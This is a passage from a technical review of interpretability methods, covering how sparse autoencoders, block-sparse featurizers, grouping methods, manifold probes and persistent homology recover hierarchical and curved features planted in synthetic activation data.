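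Results for Matching Pursuit outside this planted tree are also discouraging. On *SynthSAEBench*, it reconstructed best but had poor MCC and F1. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on GPT-2 small. The Matching Pursuit SAE again had the best reconstruction, but it absorbed more than a TopK SAE did, while Matryoshka SAEs absorbed less. The planted tree of Costa and colleagues had exactly the geometry their method assumes, so the method's success there may not carry over to other hierarchies. Current evidence favors Matryoshka training over Matching Pursuit for recovering a parent that ordinary SAEs absorb.

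### Building the tree into the SAE

With all of these SAEs, researchers have to infer afterwards which latent is the parent of which, usually from which latents fire together. Cao and colleagues show that this can produce false structure. One latent in their experiments fired on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, yet it counted as the parent of many unrelated latents because it was active so often. In another case, a latent for times and weekdays appeared to have a child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent also fired very weakly on those words.

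Their Tree SAE assigns each latent a parent, or none, and lets it fire only when that parent fires, so a child can't fire in place of its assigned parent. The loss trains each level, together with the levels above it, to reconstruct the activation, and training periodically moves unused latents to other parents. On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs absorbed about as little as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed better. The main drawback was more dead latents, which never fire.

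Cao and colleagues did not test the Tree SAE on planted trees, so whether it can recover a known hierarchy is unproven. Because the firing rule is built in, the SAE might impose a tree on features that have none. To check that a learned parent-child pair is genuine, Cao and colleagues train a probe to detect when the child latent fires, then require both the parent's and the child's directions to align with the probe's.

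This check, too, could fail on a planted tree. In the four-feature data, the probe has to separate $f_0 + f_1$ from $f_0$ alone, and the direction that does so with the widest margin is $f_1$, the child's own direction. Its cosine with the parent's direction is 0, so the check could reject a parent and child that the SAE had recovered perfectly.

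## Standard sparse autoencoders on planted circles and other curved features

A single latent can't represent a planted circle, so an SAE has to divide the circle among several. A small calculation shows how many latents give the lowest loss and what we can learn about the shape from each one.

### One latent at a time

Take a circle of radius 1 on which every point is equally likely, and an SAE that may activate only one latent per input. The SAE has $m$ latents, which point in evenly spaced directions in the circle's plane. It uses the latent nearest to each point, and the angle $\varphi$ between them is at most $\pi/m$. The best value for that latent is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves an error of squared length $\sin^2\varphi$. Averaging over the arc gives the unexplained share of the variance:

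$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/m)}{2\pi/m}\right) .$$

| Latents | Explained, one active at a time | Explained by the best single latent | L1 cost of exact reconstruction, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | 20% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 95% | 12% | 1.05 |
| 24 | 99.4% | 4% | 1.006 |

Going from 4 latents to 8 cuts the unexplained share from 18% to 5% while L0 stays at 1, so the finer tiling looks better on a plot of reconstruction error against sparsity.

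However, each latent covers less of the circle as the number of latents grows. With 8 latents, each fires on an eighth of the points, so even the best accounts for only about 12% of the variance. If the circle represented the time of day, a researcher inspecting the latents one by one would find a feature for "around midnight", another for "around 3 a.m.", and so on. No two would ever fire together, so they would look like eight separate features.

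If two latents may fire at once, three latents are enough to reconstruct the circle perfectly, but adding more still lowers the L1 penalty, as the theory section explained. When the two nearest of $m$ latents reconstruct each point exactly, their activations have an average L1 norm of $\tan(\pi/m)/(\pi/m)$, shown in the last column. This norm keeps falling towards 1 as $m$ grows, but almost all of the reduction comes from the first dozen or so latents.

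### When common shapes take latents from rare features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a unit circle, using an L1 penalty. The SAEs with more latents tiled the circle more finely and had a slightly lower total loss. The loss levelled off only after the SAEs had dozens of latents. These results roughly match the last column of the table, although a ReLU encoder can only approximate the ideal values assumed there.

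Their worry was that an SAE might use its latents to tile common shapes when it could have used them to find rare features. To study this, they treated training as an allocation problem. Feature $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of inputs and receives $n_i$ of the SAE's $N$ latents, which leaves a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ whenever the feature is active. The best allocation minimises

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

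This assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that the features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption and superposition violate these assumptions.

Suppose first that every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength. One latent reconstructs it perfectly and a second adds nothing, so the SAE learns the $N$ most frequent features. For a curved feature, the hundredth latent may still lower the loss a little. The model describes this with a power law, $L_i(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$, where a small $\beta$ means that the loss falls slowly. It also assumes that feature frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The best allocation then gives each feature a number of latents proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$, and the number of features that receive any latents grows as

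$$D(N) \propto \begin{cases} N & \text{if } \alpha < \beta, \\ N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} & \text{if } \beta < \alpha . \end{cases}$$

If $\beta$ is the smaller exponent, the share of latents that find new features shrinks towards zero as the SAE grows. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, ten times as many latents find only five times as many features.

One curved feature is enough to cause this. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, Michaud and colleagues made the most frequent feature a manifold with a small $\beta$ and every other feature a single direction. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. When the manifold already has $n$ latents, adding another lowers the loss by about $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, while adding a latent for the $i$-th most frequent feature lowers it by $i^{-1.5}$ (both relative to the frequency of the manifold). With $\beta = 0.05$,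 the two reductions are equal when the manifold has about 97 million latents and the other features have 3 million.

A circle would not cause this problem. The L1 cost in the table exceeds its limit of 1 by about $3.3/m^2$, so adding latents soon reduces this cost very little. If the most frequent feature in the simulation were a circle and the penalty strength were 0.1, the circle would take up only about 9,000 of the 100 million latents.

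Higher-dimensional shapes can take up many more latents. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres of different dimensions. For six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents, and the loss showed no sign of levelling off. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in latents lowers the loss by about a fifth. The power law can't continue indefinitely, though, because the L1 penalty sets a floor on the loss. With a penalty strength of 0.1, no SAE can bring the average loss on a unit sphere below 0.0975. The model's predictions for very large SAEs therefore extend the power law further than it can hold.

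### Features that vary in strength

The hollow spheres may also be unrealistic. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) argues that a multi-dimensional feature should be able to vary in intensity. Each point on the shape then becomes a ray from zero, and moving along the ray makes the feature stronger without changing its meaning. A circle of weekdays would become a disk or a ring with some thickness.

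When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from zero vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling. The loss levelled off once the SAEs had about two latents per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis. They consider this the strongest argument against the idea that manifolds distort how SAEs scale.

A likely explanation is that a ReLU latent's receptive field has a flat boundary. If the boundary is 0.966 from zero, then on a circle of radius 1 the latent fires within 15 degrees of its direction. At radius 0.5 it never fires, and at radius 2 it fires within 61 degrees. A flat boundary selects the same angles at every radius only if it passes through zero, and then it selects half the plane. A ReLU latent therefore can't select the same narrow range of angles when a feature's strength varies.

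The same argument doesn't apply to a TopK SAE. If the encoder has no offsets, doubling the activation doubles all the latents' values and leaves their order unchanged, so TopK can select a narrow range of angles at any strength. Michaud and colleagues didn't test TopK SAEs; the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs they tested both levelled off. Dalili and Mahdavi's TopK SAEs used hundreds of latents for a 16-dimensional feature when the limit on active latents was tight. The reassuring result may therefore hold only for some SAE designs.

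Michaud and colleagues leave open whether SAEs for real networks waste latents in this way, because nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for such networks. They tried to estimate $\alpha$ from how quickly latents' firing rates fall in two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. The rates fell with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their definition sets the exponent to $-(1+\alpha)$, so these figures would make $\alpha$ negative and place the SAEs on the harmless side of the threshold. Absorption and tiling also change latents' firing rates, so the rates are a poor guide to the frequencies of the true features.

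They also looked for tiling directly, since latents packed along one shape should point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours. Few latents in the Gemma SAEs had a very close neighbour. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined, these neighbours never fired. SAEs for an image model, Inception-v1, had many more close pairs, though these could be duplicates. So there is no clear sign of large-scale tiling in the language model, but this check would miss a coarse tiling, such as eight latents evenly spaced around a circle, where neighbours have a cosine of only 0.71.

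### Forty-eight shapes in superposition

An SAE for a real network has to handle many features at once, which a single circle doesn't test. Bhalla and colleagues tested this with the benchmark described earlier, in which each sample is a sum of points from four of 48 shapes (six variants of each of eight kinds) in 128 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million samples, varied the number of active latents, $k$, from 3 to 25, and scored each SAE on a separate million samples.

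The main score was the restricted $R^2$ described earlier, which measures how well a few selected latents reconstruct one shape's contribution. A shape that spans $k_i$ dimensions gets a high score at $n = k_i$ only if a compact group of latents represents it. On average, this score was highest near $k = 4$ and lower at smaller and larger $k$.

Bhalla and colleagues describe three regimes:

- **Shattering:** different latents represent different parts of a shape, with little overlap between them.
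- **Capture:** one small, fixed group of latents represents the whole shape, as in the subspace-recovery theorem.
- **Dilution:** several latents fire at each point and the active group changes gradually along the shape, so the shape uses many more latents than its dimensions require.

As $k$ increased, the SAEs went from shattering to capture to dilution. Bhalla and colleagues tracked this by counting the latents that respond to each shape and measuring how much of the shape each one covers. Dilution is unsurprising at $k = 25$, because each active shape has about six latents available but spans at most four dimensions, and TopK activates all 25 latents whether or not the reconstruction needs them. At $k = 3$, there are fewer active latents than active shapes.

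*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from Goodfire, where much of this research took place, places dilution between shattering and capture. Dilution does fall between them in how much the latents overlap in what they cover, but it did not appear between them as $k$ increased.

### How much the best setting captures

The peak at $k = 4$ is puzzling, because the planted shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average, so reconstructing four of them perfectly along fixed axes takes about 10.5 active latents. At $k = 4$, the SAE has only one active latent per shape, so the limits from the circle calculation apply. Two latents used one at a time explain at most 50% of a circle, three at most 71% and four at most 82%. The SAE could do better on a circle only by leaving out another active shape.

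The score might therefore peak at $k = 4$ even if the SAE doesn't fully capture any circle. Bhalla and colleagues plot the scores but don't state their values, so "capture" is best read as the most compact representation among the SAEs they tested. They also estimated which latents tend to fire together or exclude each other. The latents formed the clearest groups at a $k$ of about 8 to 16, which fits the dimension count better. No single $k$ suits every shape, since ten active latents allow 2.5 per shape, which is more than a line segment needs and too few for a torus.

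The way the restricted score selects latents may also make it too low. After picking each latent, it removes all the variation along that latent's direction. Suppose an SAE represents a circle with four latents, pointing right, up, left and down. Once the procedure has picked "right" and "up", the remaining variation is zero, so it has no reason to pick "left" or "down" over any of the other 508 latents. But the SAE's values can't be negative, so "right" and "up" reconstruct only half the circle's variance. A perfect representation would score 0.5 at $n = 2$ and might not improve at $n = 4$. (In the three-latent example given earlier, this problem didn't arise because there were no other latents to pick.)

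The formal definition of capture has a related problem. Bhalla and colleagues estimate a coupling $J_{ab}$ for each pair of latents in a group, which is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. They then average the signs:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\text{number of pairs}} \sum_{a<b} \mathrm{sign}(J_{ab}) .$$

A group counts as captured if it has about as many latents as the shape has dimensions and $\rho$ is close to 1. If the group is much larger, a $\rho$ close to −1 indicates shattering and an intermediate value indicates dilution. In the four-latent circle, "right" and "left" never fire together, nor do "up" and "down", but the other four pairs sometimes do. That gives a $\rho$ of about 1/3, so the definition could classify a perfect and compact representation as dilution. The definition suits latents that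 can take negative values, but the latents of a standard SAE can't.

These objections affect the size of the scores and the names of the regimes more than the main finding, that the same SAE design represents the same shapes very differently depending on $k$. Other benchmarks also suggest that individual latents recover curved features poorly. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) planted a mix of lines and curved shapes like the one in *Structuring Sparsity*, with four active per sample. On average, the latent whose firing best matched a feature explained 36% of that feature's contribution. *Structuring Sparsity* reports about 53% for a TopK SAE, compared with 99% for an oracle. Both averages include the lines, which suit SAEs better, so they probably overstate how well a latent recovers a curved feature.

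### Whether tiling is an error

Shi and colleagues list tiling as one way SAEs fail, but a latent that fires only "around 3 a.m." may describe one part of the circle correctly, and the full set of latents may describe all of it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* with an example from the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line of text to predict where the line will break. Its activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve in about six dimensions, and ten latents from a method related to SAEs tile that curve.

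At most counts, two of the ten latents are active, and their values rise and fall smoothly as the count increases. Using only these ten latents, Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed the 150 average activations closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. They conclude that the latents provide approximate local coordinates, and that the discrete and continuous descriptions are two views of the same object.

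For a planted circle, this defence works only if neighbouring tiles overlap. With eight latents at 45-degree intervals and two active at a time, a point 15 degrees past one latent gives that latent a value of 0.71 and the next one a value of 0.37. Together, they determine the angle exactly. If the feature doubles in strength, both values double and the angle stays the same. With only one latent active, its value is 0.97 at 15 degrees on either side, so it doesn't determine which side the point is on. If the strength can vary too, the value gives no information about the position within the arc.

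Overlapping tiles can therefore preserve the circle completely, but it would be wrong to count the eight latents as eight features. Anthropic describes a multi-dimensional feature as a continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of which is special. On a uniform circle, rotating all eight latents by the same angle gives an equally good tiling, so two training runs can produce different latents for the same circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the disagreement between SAEs trained on the same data. Gurnee and colleagues, by contrast, found similar character-count latents in dictionaries of different sizes. Unlike a uniform circle, a character count has a beginning and an end, which may fix the positions of the tiles.

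Even a faithful tiling makes the network harder to understand, because it adds pieces and interactions that Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax" on the interpretation. Tiling also makes edits less reliable. If a researcher tries to move a point from 0 to 90 degrees by adding one unit of the latent at 90 degrees, the point lands at 45 degrees and 1.41 from the origin, off the circle. To keep it on the circle, the researcher has to lower the old latents' values while raising the new ones, which requires knowing which latents belong together.

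### Reading the shape back

To recover a tiled circle, a researcher first needs to find all the latents that tile it. In a real network, the researcher has to identify them by their directions or firing patterns. Engels and colleagues, for example, clustered latents by direction and then reconstructed activations using one cluster at a time.

An incomplete group of latents can lead a researcher to conclude that a circle is an open arc. If one of eight non-overlapping latents is missing, the reconstruction shows a ring with a 45-degree gap, and the points from the gap all land at zero, along with the inputs on which the circle is absent. Including a latent that belongs to another feature would add variation unrelated to the circle.

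The researcher also needs the latents' values on many inputs, because a continuous circle and eight separate points arranged in a ring could have the same eight latent directions. Each input activates one latent fully if the points are separate, but on a continuous circle with overlapping tiles, many inputs partly activate two neighbouring latents, and the balance between them should follow the property that the circle represents. Anthropic gives a similar test for weekdays, in which it is some evidence for a continuous feature if the network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. This test is much harder when the tiles don't overlap, because the latents could switch from one day to the next without representing the points in between.

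## Probes, grouping methods and block-based decompositions on planted curved features

An SAE can preserve a circle but spread it across many latents, so a researcher has to recombine those latents to see the circle. Bhalla and colleagues do this after training by working out which latents belong together. Other researchers look for a small subspace, a labelled curve or a loop instead of single directions.

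### Grouping latents by when they fire

Bhalla and colleagues record only whether each latent fires on an input, with $s_a = +1$ if latent $a$ fires and $s_a = -1$ if it doesn't. They then fit an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets and gives every firing pattern a probability:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{a<b} J_{ab}\, s_a s_b + \sum_a h_a s_a\Bigr) .$$

The number $h_a$ reflects how often latent $a$ fires overall, and $J_{ab}$ is the coupling between two latents described in the previous section. With 512 latents there are $2^{512}$ possible patterns, far too many to sum over, so they fit the model by predicting each latent from all the others:

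$$P(s_a = +1 \mid \text{others}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-2\,(h_a + \sum_b J_{ab}\, s_b)\bigr)} .$$

This model can discount indirect links, unlike a simple count of joint firings. If latents $a$ and $b$ are connected only through a third latent that each tends to fire with, they often fire together, but their coupling is close to zero.

A standard community-detection algorithm then divides the latents into groups that are strongly coupled to each other. It uses the size of each coupling and ignores the sign, because latents that tile a circle exclude each other but still belong in the same group. Bhalla and colleagues then run PCA on each group's values to check that a few components account for most of the variation.

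Engels and colleagues had grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, which is simpler, but direction is a poor guide to which latents share a shape. Suppose twelve latents tile a circle at 30-degree intervals. Neighbours have a cosine of 0.87, but opposite latents have a cosine of −1, and latents a quarter-turn apart have a cosine of 0, as two latents for unrelated features might. A clustering algorithm can still connect the whole ring by linking neighbours. If the circle has only four latents at right angles, even neighbours are dissimilar, so the algorithm can't link them.

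Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine latents from SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, using labels to pick three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, separated the three groups most clearly. Cosine similarity and correlation between latent values did not separate them. The test was small, and the result gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure.

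On the 48 planted shapes, the groups were clearest at intermediate values of $k$. When fewer latents were active, different shapes shared latents, and when more were active, the group for a single shape broke into fragments. Bhalla and colleagues show in plots that decoding one group at a time can reproduce every kind of planted shape, but they give no recovery rate. They call grouping after training "possible but unreliable".

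TopK SAEs also break an assumption of the method. Two latents with a coupling of zero are guaranteed to be independent given the others only if every firing pattern is possible. TopK rules out most patterns. If the limit is ten and ten latents are firing, no others can fire. The couplings may still be useful for grouping, but they don't measure direct dependence exactly.

### When unrelated features fire together

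Features that often occur together are harder for any method that groups latents by firing. For two latents considered alone, the coupling is

$$J = \frac{1}{4}\log\frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}} ,$$

where $p_{11}$ is the share of inputs on which both fire, $p_{00}$ the share on which neither does, and the other two are the shares on which only one fires. Take a circle that is present on 10% of inputs, with three latents at 120-degree intervals and the nearest two active at each point. Any two of these latents have a coupling of 0.82. Now take two unrelated features that are single directions. Each fires on 10% of inputs, and they fire together on 5%. Their coupling is 0.71, so a grouping algorithm could easily join them into one two-dimensional shape that nobody planted.

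The full Ising model can remove this link if another latent explains it. But if two features occur together because of a document's topic, and the SAE has no latent for that topic, the link remains.

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram tested how co-firing features affect grouping methods. They made two versions of their planted mix of lines and curved shapes, one with independent features and one in which some features tended to fire together. They applied two grouping methods to the latents of a TopK SAE. Each score is the average share of a feature's contribution explained by its best-matching latent or group.

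| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Groups from ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Groups from partial correlations | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Grouping helped a lot when the features were independent. Correlation between features removed most of the gain from ValuePCA but only a small part of the gain from partial correlations, which measure how two latents vary together after accounting for the others. The Ising model has the same aim, so it might hold up similarly, but this experiment didn't include it. Bhalla and colleagues argue that partial correlations suit bell-shaped data and fit sparse latent values badly. In earlier work on vision models, Jerpelea and Ananthram tried a similar analysis of Ising couplings, as well as simple correlations, without much success.

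### Blocks of directions as the basic unit

A block-sparse featurizer (BSF) fixes the groups before training. Its encoder gives each block $g$ a short list of coordinates $z_g$, one for each of the block's $b$ directions. The BSF then keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms,

$$\lVert z_g \rVert_2 = \sqrt{z_{g,1}^2 + \dots + z_{g,b}^2} ,$$

and sets every other block to zero. Within a chosen block, all the coordinates can take any value, including negative ones.

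For a circle of radius 1 whose plane matches a block, the coordinates at angle $\theta$ are $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Their norm is 1 at every angle, so whether the block is selected doesn't depend on $\theta$. A TopK SAE with the same two directions would rank them separately. At 80 degrees, the first would have a value of only 0.17 and could be dropped in favor of a latent for another feature.

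In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues tested three versions:

- The *vanilla* BSF learns its encoder and decoder separately.
- The *Grassmannian* BSF keeps the directions in each block perpendicular and uses the same directions to encode and decode, with one learned scale factor.
- The *Group Lasso* BSF has no fixed limit on the number of blocks. It shrinks every block's norm by a set amount and switches off blocks that reach zero.

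Their 128 planted features occupy nearly 240 dimensions in total, but the activation space has only 128, so the features have to overlap. Four features are active on each sample, and the generator adds no noise. To score a feature, they find the block whose firing best predicts when the feature is active, then measure how much of the feature's true contribution that block reconstructs by itself.

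| Method | Average $R^2$ | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 | |
| The three BSFs | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The oracle receives the true subspaces of the active features and only fits the coordinates. The SAE was a vanilla BSF with blocks of one direction, so its latents could be negative, and the non-negative values of standard SAEs can't explain its low score. Fel and colleagues also let the SAE use as many latents for a feature as the feature has dimensions. Its score therefore differs from those of the BSFs mainly because it selects directions one at a time.

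Interference probably accounts for some of the BSFs' remaining error. If blocks of three directions are randomly oriented, four active features give an unrelated block a root-mean-square norm of about 0.3. The largest norm among 250 unrelated blocks is typically about 0.66, while an active feature's typical size is 1. If an active feature contributes less than 0.66 on some sample, an unrelated block may take its place. A planted line segment's contribution falls below 0.66 in about 38% of its occurrences, though these hold only about 6% of its variance. This calculation is only a rough guide to the error, because a trained BSF can reduce the interference.

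### Why SMixAE and MFA scored lower

SMixAE and MFA are also methods for finding multi-dimensional features. SMixAE (Francel, 2026) divides its hidden units into groups called experts and compresses each expert to a few coordinates. It passes the hidden units through a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers, and selects experts by their norms across a whole batch of inputs.

Fel and colleagues blame the leaky ReLU, because a featurizer that suppresses negative values can't treat all parts of a circle alike. They removed it and chose the experts separately for each sample, which raised the score from 0.71 to 0.85. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

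MFA stands for mixture of factor analysers, an older statistical model that Shafran and colleagues adapted for interpretability. It assumes that each activation comes from one component $c$:

$$x = \mu_c + W_c z + \varepsilon .$$

Component $c$ has a centre $\mu_c$ and a low-dimensional subspace $W_c$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. When more than one component could have produced an activation, the model averages the candidates' reconstructions with weights that add up to 1.

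This works when only one feature is active. With four active features, the activation is their sum, which an average can't reproduce. Suppose MFA found the right four components and gave each a weight of one quarter. It would reconstruct each feature at a quarter of its true size and explain a fraction $1 - (3/4)^2 \approx 0.44$ of its variance. MFA's actual scores were close to this, at 0.38 for individual features and about 0.47 for the whole activation.

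MFA had learned much better subspaces than its scores reflected. Fel and colleagues raised the score to 0.88 by picking the few subspaces that best fit each activation and jointly fitting their contributions as a sum. They present this repair as a heuristic because it drops MFA's assumptions about how activations arise. The repair can also include further training with BSF selection, so the 0.88 may not come entirely from the original subspaces.

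### A second group's test

Jerpelea and Ananthram tested the Grassmannian BSF on their own planted data and got a lower average $R^2$ of 0.77. They had expected the setup to be perfect for a BSF. They used 256 blocks of three directions and allowed four to be active, so the number of active blocks matched the number of active features and no feature needed more than one block.

This was still far above the 0.36 for single SAE latents, and better than either grouping method. Correlation between features did not change the BSF's score. Its blocks are fixed before training, so it doesn't need firing patterns to determine which directions belong together.

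When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten BSFs from different random starts, segments, spheres, helices and tori nearly always had a single block that recovered them well. Other shapes were recovered in some runs and split in others. Every feature had a single good block in at least one run, so the BSF could represent all of them. When one block was not enough to explain 80% of a feature, two usually were. In the remaining cases, even eight blocks were too few.

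A circle split between two blocks shows why the average score is low. Suppose one block holds the circle's horizontal axis, another holds its vertical axis, and the BSF activates whichever has the larger norm. Together the blocks explain 82% of the circle's variance, so the reconstruction looks fairly good, but each explains only 41%, so the score for the best single block is poor.

The score penalizes merging much less. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that each represented up to three planted lines, which is possible because a three-dimensional block has room for three perpendicular directions. With only four of 128 features active, lines that share a block seldom fire together, so a block that spans three lines exactly still explains about 95% of each line's contribution. The scores would then show three good recoveries, even though the BSF had represented three separate lines as one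 three-dimensional feature.

Blocks of different sizes might prevent such mergers. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained a BSF with a mixture of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks, but the larger blocks had larger norms, so ordinary selection chose them even for the lines. After they corrected for block size, the small blocks were chosen too often. Two other selection rules also failed. Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that a good assignment of features to blocks would have a lower loss than equal-sized blocks, but training didn't find it. Once a block had learned a feature, moving that feature to another block would have raised the loss for a long time.

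### Making blocks compete for a feature

To find out how a feature becomes split between two blocks, Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks where this had happened. Both blocks began to specialise in the feature at about the same time, and their subspaces initially became more similar. The subspaces then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular, and each held a different part of the feature.

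Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that each block learns only from the samples on which it fires, which reinforces its differences from the other block. They admit that this doesn't fully explain the pattern. Two perpendicular parts reconstruct a feature best when both fire, but the limit of four active blocks discourages this. Using 128 or 512 blocks instead didn't prevent splitting. Raising the limit made splitting worse, and with eight active blocks, no single block recovered any feature. The limit's effect matters for real networks because their true L0 is unknown.

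Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the BSF selects blocks:

1. For each sample, it considers the blocks in order of their norms, largest first.
2. It skips a block whose subspace overlaps noticeably with that of a block it has already accepted, and records a win for the accepted block.
3. If the overlap between two blocks becomes large, the one with more wins permanently excludes the other whenever they compete.

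The two stages are necessary because blocks that will end up representing different features can look similar early in training. The rule therefore starts after about 16 passes through the data, and its early decisions are reversible. When two blocks share a feature, step 2 stops them from firing together. Each then has to reconstruct the whole feature on the samples where it fires, so their subspaces become more alike until step 3 removes one.

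On the correlated data, the share of well-recovered shapes rose from 77% to 90%. (The first figure matches the BSF's average $R^2$, but the two measure different things.) The rule assumes that separate features occupy subspaces with little overlap, which is true of randomly oriented planted shapes. In a real network, two related features might overlap enough that one block wrongly excludes the other.

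### Why the two scores for BSFs differ

The gap between 0.77 and the other study's 0.93 to 0.97 is too large to be explained by chance differences between random starts. If each feature's score varied independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average over 128 features would have a standard deviation of only about 0.02.

The settings are a more likely cause. Fel and colleagues report each method at the best configuration from a sweep over the number of blocks, their size and how many are active. Their best vanilla BSF used blocks of four directions, one more than any planted shape needs. They also trained for a few hundred passes through the data. Jerpelea and Ananthram used one standard configuration with blocks of three directions, and their encoder lacked the learned scale factor. Using the Grassmannian version can't explain the gap by itself, because that version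 also scored at least 0.93 in the first study. Running each group's code with the other's settings would help identify the cause.

The SAE scores of 0.53 and 0.36 differ at least partly because the first study's scoring allowed the SAE several latents per multi-dimensional feature, while the second study scored one latent at a time.

In both tests, the generator also follows the assumptions from which the BSF was derived, so the BSF's lead over SAEs may not hold on a language model's activations. The splits and mergers occurred even though the data suited the method.

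### A probe that learns the curve

If a researcher already knows which property to look for, labels can replace much of this search. But a linear probe can give a misleading result for a circle. Suppose a network stores an angle $\theta$ perfectly, as $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ in two perpendicular directions. A linear probe trained to predict $\theta$ as a number from 0 to 360 degrees explains only 61% of its variance, because the label jumps where the circle closes. A probe for $\cos\theta$ would score perfectly, but the researcher would have to know in advance to use the cosine.

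Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduces a Manifold Probe that learns the target as well. For a label $z$, it looks for a function $f$ and a linear readout $w \cdot x + b$ that agree as closely as possible:

$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(z) - w \cdot x - b)^2\bigr], \qquad \mathbb{E}[f] = 0, \quad \mathbb{E}[f^2] = 1 .$$

The two conditions rule out a constant $f$. In practice, a penalty also keeps $f$ smooth. The probe then finds another function, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it can no longer predict new functions on held-out data. For the planted circle, it would find $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, or a rotated version of them, and could not predict any later function. The number of predictable functions is therefore the number of dimensions the circle spans.

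These functions describe the curve but not where it lies in activation space. A second regression finds the direction $u_k$ along which the activation changes with each function $f_k$. The estimated manifold is then

$$\hat\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z) .$$

Modell proves that, with unlimited data, this recovers the true manifold even in superposition, as long as the labelled property is independent of everything else in the activation. But real properties are often correlated. For example, a planted circle might be accompanied by a second feature in a perpendicular direction, which fires with a strength of 1 on 60% of inputs in one half of the circle and on 20% in the other half. The average activation for each angle then includes part of the second feature, so the estimated circle tilts by about 14 degrees towards that feature's direction. Correlated features can therefore also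 distort a supervised method, even though it doesn't have to decide which latents to group.

Modell demonstrates the probe on the language model Llama 2-7b, where the true manifolds are unknown, so the paper doesn't give a recovery rate for planted curves. One demonstration used the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books. The most predictable function was close to the year, and a combination of the first five functions separated the decades. Held-out data guard against functions that fit noise, but not against the tilt just described, because they contain the same correlation.

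Modell also used the estimated curve to steer the model towards chosen years, with some success. However, the added vectors were 100 times the estimated positions on the curve, so the result supports a causal role for the vectors' directions more than for the curve's precise shape. The method also needs many examples relative to the size of the activation, perhaps tens of thousands for the largest models.

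### Counting loops with persistent homology

Persistent homology records which holes appear in a cloud of points at each scale, without needing labels or a dictionary. In a common version, two points are connected when their distance is below a scale $r$, and three mutually connected points form a filled triangle. As $r$ grows, the connections may form a loop around an empty region. At a larger scale, triangles fill the region and the loop disappears. A loop that lasts over a wide range of scales is more likely to reflect the shape of the data than to come from a chance gap between points.

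For 100 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the loop appears at $r = 0.06$, when neighbours connect. It disappears at about 1.73, the side length of the largest equilateral triangle that fits inside the circle. In random data, most loops disappear soon after they form.

The method needs the circle to be isolated first. If three other features of unit size are active on every sample, they add about 6 to the squared distance between any two activations. The loop would appear only at a distance of about 2.45 and disappear at about 3, and the variation in the other features would probably hide it altogether. A researcher would have to apply the method to the contributions of one block or one group of latents, or to activations averaged by label.

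Grande and Meilă (2026), in *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data*, tested persistent cohomology on isolated shapes. This method is closely related to persistent homology but also assigns angles to the points. It found one significant loop in a noisy planted circle and two in a planted torus, the correct number for each shape.

They then asked which known angle explains each loop. Their method takes a list of candidates and estimates how many full turns each one makes around the loop. On the circle, the estimates were close to 1 for $\theta$, 2 for $2\theta$ and 3 for $3\theta$, and zero for functions that don't wrap around. The method favors the candidates that change most slowly, so it selected $\theta$ over the faster alternatives, and on the torus it selected the two basic angles over mixtures such as their sum. The method clearly succeeded in these tests, but they used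 clean examples with one shape at a time.

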